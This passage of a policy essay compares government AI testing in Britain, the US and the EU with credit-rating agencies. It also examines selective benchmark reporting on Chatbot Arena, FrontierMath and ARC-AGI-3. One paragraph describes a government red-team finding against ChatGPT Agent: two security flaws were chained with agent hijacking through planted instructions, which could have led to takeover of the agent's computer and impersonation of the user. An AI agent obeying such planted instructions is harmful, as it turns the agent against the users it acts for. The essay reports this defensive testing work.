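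On these criteria, a government should test whether a model can help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, while private evaluators check more ordinary claims and try out new methods. Having a public body appoint private auditors deserves more attention in AI. It resembles the system of assigned raters that Congress wanted for structured finance after 2008.

### How the British institute gets and tests models

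The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that giving it one would take legislation. When an MP asked in 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

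The institute therefore relies on voluntary agreements with the main developers. For a while these worked well. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of very few organisations that had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In 2024 the institute said it tested whether a model could help people misuse chemistry, biology or computer security, whether it could harm society by manipulating people, whether it could act on its own in ways that limit human control, and how easily users could get around its safeguards. Testers began with automated questions and tasks, which took a few days to run, or a week or two including checking and writing up the results. If a result was worrying, they spent another week or two working by hand. After a large jump in capability, experts might spend several more weeks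 probing the model or measuring how much it helped human volunteers.

A full investigation could take more than a month, and the developer decides how long before launch to hand over the model. A developer that allows ten days gets the light version of the test, even if nobody intended to weaken it. The institute called its testing tiers an ideal that it was still working towards.

Even so, the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In spring 2026 the institute judged Anthropic's first Mythos model substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before, and the government passed the warning on to British businesses.

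### Who decides what the institute publishes

The public learns most about models that anyone can download, because the institute can test them without asking the developer for access. It recently reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

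Results on unreleased models may reach the public through the developer, as the institute's finding about Astra and its monitors did. A reader who sees an official finding in a company's document can't tell what else the officials found, or whether they would have given that finding more prominence.

Ministers also have a say in what the institute publishes. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In the letter, the institute said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

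This is blunt language from an organisation that depends on developers' goodwill, but criticising a whole industry's techniques is easier than calling one company's new model unsafe. The letter also suited Burnham, who was calling for an international agreement on AI. It is less clear whether he would have asked the institute to publish advice that embarrassed his government.

A public body at least answers to a legislature, whereas a rating agency owed nothing to most of the people who used its ratings. But that accountability can be slow. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026 and got no confirmation until September. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The episode looks more like poor scheduling than concealment, but the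 committee wanted the meeting as evidence for an inquiry it was trying to finish.

### CAISI and classified testing in the United States

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements from 2024, so every major American developer had now volunteered for testing before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

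By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

The best-documented example of this kind of work is from 2025, and OpenAI described it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites on a person's behalf, and found two new security flaws. It combined these flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will read them. The attack worked about half the time, although other protections had seemed to make the flaws harmless.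 A real attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

Both institutes clearly made OpenAI's products safer. OpenAI had good reason to welcome the help, since it got a free security check and could announce the flaws after fixing them. The episode shows that government testers can find flaws that a developer's staff have missed, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could publish a verdict the developer wanted to suppress.

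American testing has since become more secretive. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the main American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

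The administration finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and that the process was productive, but the public has no way to check this.

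A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, so keeping it secret is justified. But that doesn't explain why the government can't confirm that it tested a particular model, or say in general terms what standard the model had to meet. Investors in mortgage securities could at least see the ratings they relied on.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu also criticises the process because the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and nobody outside the agency has the expertise and authority to catch its mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they take no money from developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

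A second technical opinion would be an improvement, but these centres would be more independent of OpenAI or Anthropic than of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The British institute relied on voluntary access, which developers could withhold. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute the model. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a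 month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it would again have access to the most powerful models before release. It was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan partly credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

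British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, and the announcement did not list every model under test. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

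There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or the White House was punishing the institute for a bad review, so the episode differs from an arranger taking its business to a more lenient rating agency. It could still affect the institute's judgment, because officials now know that they can lose access almost overnight and may need diplomacy to get it back. That gives them a reason to avoid offending the developers or Washington. The institute's blunt letter in November is some evidence that they haven't become timid.

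The institute might depend less on this access if it did other work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri favour such a change and suggest research on ways to verify how companies use AI and on tracing the actions of AI agents. They argue that Britain could be an honest broker because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower. This is a good argument that the institute is independent, but being outside both countries is also why it has so little leverage over the companies.

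### Governments that want AI companies to succeed

A rating agency profited when its clients sold more bonds. Governments also gain taxes, jobs and military power when AI companies do well, though their testers don't receive a bonus for the companies' success.

In the United States, CAISI's official role includes promoting the AI industry. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made it the industry's main point of contact in the government, and its 2026 agreements reflect his directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST says one purpose of the agreements is to understand international AI competition. A centre with these duties can test honestly, but its testing and promotional roles will sometimes conflict.

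CAISI's work on foreign models suggests one way this could matter. In September 2025, it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well be right, but a government that publishes weaknesses in a rival country's models and may keep results on its own companies' models confidential will give readers a lopsided picture.

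Britain has less to protect because it has no major developer of its own, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The government is trying to change that, with £500 million to invest directly in British AI firms and a further £1.1 billion for hardware. If one of those firms builds a leading model, the institute will have to test a model from a company in which the state has a financial stake.

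Britain also wants to sell AI testing. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the government thinks the domestic industry for checking AI systems could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They propose that the institute help firms become trusted providers and help set requirements for government contracts, and they mention Apollo Research as part of the existing cluster. They accept that the institute would need a wider mandate to do this. The proposal would strengthen the supply of evaluators, but the institute would then be promoting firms that depend on the developers it tests.

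### Officials with ties to developers

Governments have trouble recruiting experts who have never worked for a developer. Collin Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI before taking charge of CAISI in 2026. Burns moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic, but lost the job after four days, and Chris Fall took over. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials had worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

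Burns had given up the shares, as most conflict-of-interest rules require. A former employee may still have friends and loyalties at the company, as critics say of METR's staff, but that concern would also apply to OpenAI, where Burns had worked too. The reported objection was to Anthropic in particular, which makes it look more like a political objection than a general rule about independence. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, so its leaders have less protection than they would at an agency established by Congress.

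The British case concerns a different body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The government reportedly let him keep both posts at first, with a promise to stay out of ARIA's Anthropic-related business. He resigned from ARIA after criticism. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), MPs asked what checks the government had made and whether it would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

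The Clifford case shows that officials thought recusal was enough in a situation that many people found unacceptable. It is not direct evidence about the AI Security Institute's tests, because Clifford did not run the institute. But officials may one day have to apply the same rules to somebody who leaves the institute to join a company just after testing its model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

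A government may also be a developer's customer, which gives it good reason to want honest tests. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful customer may also want a model to have fewer restrictions.

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

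Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

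The Pentagon is fighting Anthropic in court, and one of its agencies, the NSA, also grades Anthropic's models using a secret standard. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. Neither case was about the accuracy of a test, and there is no public evidence that the dispute has affected a grade. CAISI also renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic during the dispute. But if the NSA did treat Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, outsiders would have no way to tell.

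Politics can also affect which private evaluators a government trusts. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed an accord that endorses outside audits but has no legal force. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reported that officials had been sceptical of the best-qualified evaluators because many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, who has also questioned METR's independence, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

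Some scepticism is reasonable, since an evaluator's beliefs about AI can influence its findings. But a government that chose evaluators for their politics would have the same power as an issuer that picks a sympathetic rater. Evaluators would also soon learn to hide opinions the government disliked.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest towards removing the need for the developer's consent. Under its AI Act of 2024, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

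These enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work. The office cannot routinely evaluate every model, and the Act does not make developers wait for its approval before a launch, so its tests could come after a model is already in use. The power to demand access is useful even when unused, because a developer negotiating with the office knows it can't simply refuse.

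The office buys some of its expertise from outside, including through a small contract with METR. European taxpayers therefore pay for work that METR would never accept a developer's money to do. Public payment avoids the conflict of interest that comes with developer fees, but METR still isn't wholly independent of developers because it needs their cooperation for its other assessments. A contractor in that position might hesitate to help the office build a case against OpenAI or Anthropic. The office could reduce this problem by employing more of its own testers, if it can compete with the salaries AI companies pay.

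Legal powers can also create new political pressure. The companies most likely to face an evaluation are American, and the US government has already shown that it will tell them which foreign officials may see their models. A European demand for access to an unreleased model would be a much harder test of the law than a request for documents about one already on sale.

### Which parts of the conflict remain

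| Feature | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI and the US classified process | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the rater? | The developer agrees to each arrangement, and Washington may object | The developer volunteers, and the NSA decides which models are covered | The office can open an evaluation without the developer's consent |
| Who pays? | British taxpayers | American taxpayers | European taxpayers, including for outside experts |
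| Who controls publication? | The institute and ministers for official reports, the developer for its system card | The government and the developer, and neither has to publish | The office, subject to rules on trade secrets |
| Who relies on the result? | Ministers, developers and readers of system cards | Federal agencies and developers | The office itself, which can order changes and impose fines |
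| How soon do errors show? | Slowly for claims about rare disasters | Slowly, and secrecy makes them harder for outsiders to find | Slowly, though the office can reopen the question |

Developers pay no fee to any of the three bodies, which removes the feature of credit ratings that most worried reformers. Only the EU AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent. None of the three guarantees that the public will see the results, and the American process gives the public less assurance of seeing them than the issuer-pays model did.

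Government testing institutes are subject to political interests instead of the influence of a fee, and these interests are less predictable than an issuer's wish for a higher rating. A government may favour a national company, punish one that has defied it, or publicise a danger that helps justify its policies. Readers can't adjust for these motives if they don't know which one applies.

Outsiders could compare one government's findings with another's. Britain and the United States want different things from the AI industry, so if their institutes tested the same model and reached the same conclusion, that conclusion would be more credible. Microsoft has agreements with both institutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, and OpenAI has worked with both. For outsiders to make the comparison, each institute would have to publish its own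 findings, including where it disagreed with the other.

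## Selective testing and selective publication

Rating shopping can mislead investors even when every rater is honest, so independent testers would be only a partial remedy if a developer could choose which of the testers' results to publish. Developers also have more results to choose from than issuers did, because an issuer had three large agencies to try, while a developer can test dozens of versions of a model on hundreds of benchmarks.

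### How honest ratings mislead

The economists Skreta and Veldkamp modelled the process in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). They assumed that every agency makes an unbiased forecast of a security's value and that the issuer sees the forecasts before deciding which to publish. If the security is simple, the agencies nearly agree, and the issuer gains little from a second opinion. If it is complex, the forecasts vary more, the highest one is further above the true value, and the issuer has a reason to seek it out. Published ratings are then too high on average, even though no agency inflated its forecast.

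Skreta and Veldkamp meant their model to explain the timing of the crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades, so the conflict of interest alone cannot explain why inflated ratings appeared when they did. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that they appeared once securities had become harder to assess.

Suppose an issuer gets several ratings of one security, and each equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. On average, the higher of two such ratings is 0.56 standard deviations above the true quality, and the excess grows with the number of ratings. The table also gives the bias in notches, the single steps on a rating scale, for agencies that disagree a little and agencies that disagree a lot.

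| Results obtained | Average excess of the best result, in standard deviations | Bias if the standard deviation is half a notch | Bias if the standard deviation is two notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 notches | 1.1 notches |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 notches | 1.7 notches |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 notches | 3.1 notches |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.0 notches | 4.0 notches |

Each extra try adds less bias than the one before, and going from 10 tries to 27 adds less than half a standard deviation. But the bias grows in direct proportion to the noise, and complexity matters so much because it adds noise.

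An investor who knows how many ratings the issuer obtained, and how much agencies usually disagree, can subtract the expected excess. The corrected rating is still uncertain but no longer too high on average. The harm comes from hiding the number of ratings, which prevents this correction. Investors could assume that every issuer had tried all three agencies, but they would then mark down an issuer that had tried only one, and that issuer would find it hard to prove that it had no other ratings.

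All this assumes that the ratings are of the same thing, but a developer that tests ten versions of a model is choosing among products that may really differ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the test's random error and τ the standard deviation of the versions' true quality, with both normally distributed. On average, the best of ten scores exceeds the average version's true quality by about 1.54 × √(σ² + τ²), and a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead is real. The rest is luck. If σ and τ are both 10 points, the winner leads by about 22 points, of which 11 are a real improvement and 11 will probably vanish in a retest.

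An investor gains nothing when an issuer shops for a rating, because the mortgages are the same whichever agency grades them. By contrast, a developer that tests ten versions of a model and releases the highest-scoring one gives its customers a better model, although the score is inflated.

### Shopping and catering in the mortgage market

If ratings shopping was common, securities with one published rating should have done worse than securities with two or three, because the single rating may have been the best of several. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, especially if that agency was S&P, and that their downgrades tended to be more severe.

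This is good but indirect evidence of ratings shopping, because it comes from published ratings and not from the ones that issuers turned down. Securities with a single rating may also have been riskier for other reasons, and the result for S&P could reflect that agency's own standards.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied CDOs, the securities that arrangers built from tranches of other deals. They found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid a premium for the second rating. Rating shopping alone cannot easily explain this, because agreement between two honest agencies should be reassuring. They also found that when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency tended to raise its rating above what its own model supported, so the two ratings were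 not fully independent.

The two studies cover different securities and different outcomes, so both can be right. Issuers may have shopped across structured finance in general while the agencies catered to them on CDOs. A rule that made issuers publish every provisional rating would expose shopping but do little about catering, because an agency that has loosened its standards gives the issuer no stricter rating to publish.

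### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The closest parallel in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical method then assigns each model a strength, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

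Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some developers tested many versions on Arena under code names before putting one on the public leaderboard. Between January and March 2025 they traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. They disclosed this interest, and most of their evidence consists of counts.

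Meta's launch also showed that a real score can belong to a different product from the one released, a problem that has little to do with luck. Its leaderboard entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised to please human voters. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Levin describes a similar practice among bankers, who substituted worse assets at the last minute.

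To measure how much a developer could gain from private testing, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same Cohere model without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. Two identical models would therefore score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

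LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly says that the experiment found only ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only its best score can benefit from ordinary noise alone. With errors of this size, publishing the better of two scores would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 22.

The team also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so a large part of the gap was probably a real difference in how much voters liked the answers.

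The paper's simulations are less convincing. In one passage, testing 10 variants raises the score by about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 raises it by only about 50. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 results exceeds the true score by about 2.25 standard deviations, so this gain implies noise of about 5 points. More votes in LMArena's analysis would explain why this is less than half the noise in Cohere's experiment.

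An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. No customer would notice that, but it could decide which company comes first.

LMArena also argued that the bias fades because visitors keep voting after a model's release, and those later votes are not selected. If Arena pooled 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 later ones, an 11-point bias would shrink to about 7, and it would approach zero as more votes arrived. Credit ratings had no such automatic correction. But the bias is largest at launch, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) noted that developers routinely cite Arena rankings in their launch announcements.

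LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two or three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the claim that LMArena reserved private testing for a favoured few, but it doesn't address the statistical problem. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena skipped this problem in its first reply. He thinks that letting companies test dozens of models and publish only the best score encourages them to game the leaderboard and hides their other scores.

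### What Arena changed

Arena (2026) has since tightened several rules. Once it starts testing a publicly available model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the tested one, and Arena removes the model if it differs. These rules would have made Meta's substitution much harder.

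LMArena now labels scores based on votes from before a model's release "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. In 2025 it had planned to use such a label only when a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

Developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. LMArena said in an introduction to the site that it allows this to help companies learn what to release. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every result, including those of private variants, and a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. Arena's policy contains neither rule. It also doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants a developer tried, which readers would need to know to correct the score.

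Private testing also benefits developers by giving them a large sample of the questions that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data. To see how much such data might help, they gave three versions of a small model extra training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Arena. They compared each version with a Meta model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The win rate was 23.5% for the version with no Arena data, 42.7% for the 30% version and 49.9% for the 70% version. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the version with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the version with none.

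LMArena answered that a language model had judged the Arena-Hard contests, so the experiment could not show an equal gain among human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the contrast with MMLU still suggests that a developer can make its model much better at Arena's kind of question without making it better in general. Arrangers did something similar when they adjusted a mortgage pool to suit a rating agency's model.

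### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

A developer can also get a better score by changing the conditions of a test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, when no other model had passed 2%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public around the same time. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see the questions and answers, apart from a held-out set. Epoch AI said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the relationship until around the o3 announcement.

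ZDNet Korea calls the arrangement obvious cheating, which goes beyond the evidence. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them. But when a company pays for a benchmark, sees most of the answers and announces its own score, outsiders need more than a verbal promise to believe the result.

Epoch ran its own test of o3 after OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and got about 10%. The gap could have had innocent causes. OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released o3 was a different version from December's. The higher score got the attention, although OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower one close to Epoch's.

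Unlike a rating agency that caters to a client, Epoch published a score less than half its funder's. The main failures were secrecy about the funding and a headline number obtained under conditions that ordinary users would not have.

OpenAI's more recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show how disclosure changes such a case. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, and Mowshowitz quoted both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

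Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, well below Astra's 100% on an adapted setup but above Astra's score on the standard one. Astra's 100% isn't comparable with Fable's 79%, because only Astra had an adapted setup. But the 100% is useful to customers who plan to build software around Astra and would adapt it to the model anyway. Because both of Astra's scores are public, readers can use the one that fits their purpose.

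### Which benchmarks developers advertise

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each leads on 15 of 30 benchmarks. Each developer can then publish accurate results for ten benchmarks and show its own model ahead on all of them.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines how 11 developers announced 139 model releases in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements analysed.

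Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they advertised their own models. They also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety, but the study excluded system cards, where developers usually put safety results.

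Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks work more as flexible storytelling devices than as standard measurements. Their figures are strong evidence that launch announcements are a poor basis for comparing models, but much weaker evidence of shopping, because the researchers could count only the results that developers published. A developer of video models also has good reasons to use benchmarks that a developer of coding models ignores.

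Luck can also shift scores considerably on small benchmarks. AIME 2025 has 30 problems. A model with an 80% chance of solving each one would average 80%, but its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best of ten runs would typically be around 91%. Averaging the ten runs would avoid this upward bias, so readers need to know which figure the developer reported.

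Readers usually lack details of this kind. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They looked for the basic settings needed to repeat each test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

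Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did, though both reported poorly. In 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings on average and developers supplied 0.0%. The database may have missed settings that some developers published, so the true figure for developers is probably higher.

Few results get a second check like Epoch's test of o3. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so chance probably explains some of these disagreements, and differences in setup explain others. Results from only the developer were most common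 for tests of AI agents (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure is encouraging, but it cannot include the confidential tests on which developers base much of their system cards.

### Whether ranking firms earn money from developers

Arena earns money from companies of the kind it ranks. LMArena (2026) said in January that its revenue came from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies it works with, but did not say whether each of them pays. LMArena launched the service in September 2025 and advertised it to model developers as a source of analysis based on feedback from the site's users. The Next Web reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so an unhappy customer can buy less.

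An issuer paid a rating agency for the rating itself, whereas Arena sells private analysis, and its published policy mentions no fee for a place on the public leaderboard. Arena also has less control over a score than a rating committee had over a grade, because the public casts the votes. But Arena decides how often each model appears, when to retire a model, how many private tests it has room for and how it turns votes into scores. A firm that wanted to please a large customer could do so through any of these decisions.

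The patterns that Singh and colleagues criticised predate Arena's paid service, so revenue from that service cannot have caused them. There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a ranking since. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, which would make crude favouritism easier to catch. However, it has more incentive to favour paying developers than it did when it was a university project.

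Other ranking firms have similar customers. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that Design Arena, a site that compares models on design work, reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026. Sacra attributes the growth mainly to contracts with leading AI developers, which pay for services including private evaluations and launch-day benchmarking. If Sacra is right, Design Arena's business is closer to that of the rating agencies than Arena's service is, because the developer is paying for a result it can use in its marketing.

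Artificial Analysis describes itself as an independent benchmarking company. It sells custom benchmarking and advice, and says its work spans the whole AI industry, including model developers. The description doesn't include how much of its income comes from those developers.

Epoch AI says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit back into its mission. Before it accepts paid work, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. The FrontierMath agreement shows that this condition should also cover the right to name the customer. None of these firms' descriptions states what share of revenue comes from the largest developer. That share would be the best guide to how much a firm has to lose by ranking that developer lower.

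### Telling shopping from advertising

Testing private variants on Arena is the clearest case of shopping. A developer sees several results, publishes one and does not have to disclose how many there were. This is less harmful than an issuer's shopping, because some of the winner's lead is real and later votes correct much of the rest. Reporting the best of ten runs as if it were the only one would also be shopping, and neither mitigating factor would apply. Silent exit, the right to leave an outside evaluator's assessment without public notice, gives a developer a similar opportunity.

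Catering requires the rater to change its standards for a client, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of Arena's problems came from gradual concessions to large developers, though LMArena would dispute this. Even if they are right, Arena gave those developers more chances to select a good score but did not raise the scores itself, whereas the rating agencies raised CDO ratings above what their own models produced.

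Most of the remaining practices are advertising. A launch post full of favourable benchmarks is selective, as advertising usually is, but anyone with access to the released model can run the missing tests. OpenAI's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are fairly honest advertising. The FrontierMath announcement was worse because readers did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Meta's Llama 4 entry is closer to substitution than to advertising, since the winning version was not the one Meta released.

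These cases count as shopping rather than advertising when outsiders cannot recover the missing result. Anyone can test a released model on a benchmark that its developer left out of an announcement, but nobody outside Meta can test the Llama 4 variants it discarded, just as investors could not see a rating that an arranger had turned down. Outsiders often cannot run tests of dangerous capabilities either. If a developer ran such a test several times and published only the most reassuring result, outsiders would have little chance of noticing. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but such evidence would be unlikely to become public even if one had.

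## Whether payment, appointment or competition biases the rater

Rating shopping doesn't explain why agencies rated CDOs more highly than their own models supported. Critics of the issuer-pays model usually blame one of three things: the issuer paid the agency, the issuer chose it, or several agencies competed for the same business. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. An AI evaluator like METR, which takes no fees from developers, already largely avoids the bias if payment causes it, but refusing fees may not help much if the cause is the client's power to choose its evaluator.

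### When lying pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency as weighing the fee against the risk that a false rating poses to its reputation.

In their model, an agency studies an investment and privately learns, with some error, whether it is good or bad. As in the mortgage market, the issuer pays only for a rating it wants to publish, so an agency with bad news can earn its fee, F, only by reporting good news instead. If the investment then defaults, investors realise that the agency lied, and they ignore its ratings from then on. The agency loses its future profits, R. If q is the chance of exposure, the agency inflates the rating when

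F > q × R

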